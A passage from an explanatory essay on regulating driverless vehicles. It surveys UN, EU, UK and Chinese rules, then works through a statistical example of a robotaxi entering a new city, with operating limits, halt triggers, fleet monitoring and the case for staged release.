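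The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted its first global regulations for fully automated driving on June 24, 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, show that its test methods are credible, record safety data and monitor its cars after release. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft centred on a safety case and set no numerical performance thresholds. The US delegation supported adoption, but the rules do not bind American companies unless NHTSA writes them into US law.

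European Union authorities must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles suggested a maximum of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, less than half the US rate of 1.09 used earlier. A fleet would need to drive about 750 million miles without a death to demonstrate that it meets this limit, so before release a manufacturer can only argue that its cars will do so.

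The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines two of the standards above. It requires safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make British roads safer overall. It also provides for licensed operators to oversee journeys with no responsible person in the car. In 2025 the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

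China supported the UN rules and is writing its own. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the national regulation was based on the UN draft but was more detailed.

### A robotaxi enters a new city

Suppose a company's driverless cars have had 28 injury crashes in 40 million miles in two dry cities, or 0.7 per million miles. The company wants to expand to a rainy city with trams, where human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles. Its cars have driven 200,000 miles there with safety drivers supervising. Nobody was hurt, but simulations suggest that one takeover prevented an injury crash.

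One crash in 200,000 miles is a rate of 5 per million, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 28, so the local testing cannot show whether the car is safer than human drivers. The decision depends on how relevant the old record is. The formula used earlier to combine old and new evidence gives these results:

| Weight of each old mile | Estimated injury crashes per million miles | 5% chance that the true rate is above |
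|---|---|---|
| One tenth of a local mile | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| One hundredth of a local mile | 2.1 | 5.8 |

The car is almost certainly safer than human drivers with the first weight, but could well be worse with the second. The evaluator cannot calculate the right weight, so the company should have to defend its choice by comparing the streets, weather and traffic of the three cities.

A cautious evaluator can still approve a small start. If the true rate is 5.8, the fleet would have one expected injury crash in about 170,000 miles, which 50 cars driving 100 miles a day would cover in five weeks. Human drivers would have about 0.7 over the same distance, so even this pessimistic case adds only about a third of a crash. The evaluator sets 170,000 miles as the cap before the first review and adds limits for the other gaps:

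| Subject | Evidence at hand | Gap | Limit on initial operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trams | 500 simulated encounters | Few real ones | No left turns across tram tracks |
| Heavy rain | Light rain only | No driverless miles | End service before heavy rain arrives |
| School buses | 300 staged stops, no illegal pass | The failure rate could still be 1% | No driving near schools when children arrive or leave |
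| Remote help | 3,000 correct answers in the old cities | No test of a citywide network failure | Disconnect the whole test fleet at once before launch |
| Emergency crews | Drills with the fire department | No real fires | Staff able to reach any car within ten minutes |

Companies often offer rides to their own employees before the public, as Waymo planned to do in four new cities in July 2026. This limits which passengers are at risk, but it doesn't protect pedestrians or other drivers. A cap on mileage reduces the risk to them as well.

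The company and the regulator should agree on the events that trigger a halt before the first ride, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse one:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| After hitting a person, a car moves before anyone has confirmed that it is safe | Suspend every fleet that uses the software |
| A car illegally passes a school bus | Extend the ban near schools to all school hours and bus routes until a fix passes its tests |
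| A car blocks an ambulance or drives into a fire scene | Close the area to the fleet, and suspend the service if it happens again |
| Two injury crashes occur before the first review, whoever caused them | Stop until investigators have examined both |

The rule about emergency crews reflects a current federal concern. In July 2026, the US Department of Transportation said a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders" endangers the public (Law360, *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*). *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a bill that would standardise what companies do when their cars encounter emergency crews.

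The rule about two injury crashes can easily miss a high crash rate. If the true rate is 0.9 per million miles, the rule would stop the service by mistake only about 1% of the time. But if the true rate is 5.8, there is a 74% chance of fewer than two crashes, and the service would continue. The evaluator therefore also has to review near misses, traffic violations and remote answers, which are common enough to reveal a problem in five weeks.

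Halting the service should not strand cars in traffic the way the San Francisco blackout did. Unless the fault makes it unsafe to keep driving, the cars should stop taking new passengers, finish their trips and return to the depot.

### Monitoring the fleet and checking a fix

Before release, the company should write down the rates of crashes, violations and requests for help that it expects, and compare them with the actual rates afterwards. Favarò and colleagues describe extra monitoring of this kind as Waymo rolls out new software to its fleet. If a rate is much worse than predicted, the safety case contains a mistake, even if the rate is still better than human drivers'.

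A fix needs its own evidence. Engineers first reproduce the fault with the old software, because a test that the old software passes cannot show that the new software is better. They then run the new software through the same scenario and the rest of the library, because a change can break something else. Waymo says this is how the violations in Austin happened.

The next step is to install the fix in a random share of the cars. Suppose the old software illegally passed 1 in every 200 stopped school buses. About 600 encounters without an illegal pass would show with 95% confidence that the updated cars do better. If the fleet meets 2,000 stopped buses a week and a tenth of the cars have the fix, that would take three weeks. Until then, the other cars would still have the fault, so they should stay away from school buses. Updating every car at once would provide the same evidence in about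 two days, but would expose the whole fleet to any new fault.

### Release early or wait for proof

The case for early deployment is that waiting also hurts people. Waymo reports that its cars have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If such a fleet replaced 4 million miles of human driving a week, keeping it off the road would mean about 12 more injury crashes a week. As noted earlier, the company would also have to operate a service before it could show statistically that its cars reduce deaths.

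People who want stricter proof reply that this calculation uses the record of a fleet that turned out well. A regulator considering a new company does not know whether it will resemble Waymo, and pedestrians did not agree to be part of the test. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, calls the UN rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

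Much of this disagreement depends on whether someone can stop a bad system quickly. Suppose a new system is either as safe as Waymo's or has twice the injury crash rate of human drivers. If it will drive 100 million miles either way, releasing it reduces expected injury crashes only when the chance that it is the safe version is above 55%. A doubled injury rate takes about 3 million miles to become clear. If a regulator would stop the bad version at that point, a 4% chance is enough.

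This is a strong argument for staged release, but only if someone can actually stop the rollout. California could bar driverless Waymos from freeways within a week, whereas Austin's school district could only ask the company to pause during school hours. The calculation also leaves out rare disasters, which may give no warning in the first 3 million miles, and it treats injuries to different people as interchangeable. In practice, a 4% chance that the system is good would therefore be far too low a threshold.

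Regulators should allow early deployment when the company has a credible safety case, the initial fleet is small, and an authority outside the company receives the mileage and incident data and can order a halt. Without such an authority, the public has to rely on the company to stop its own service, so the argument for requiring stricter proof before release is much stronger.
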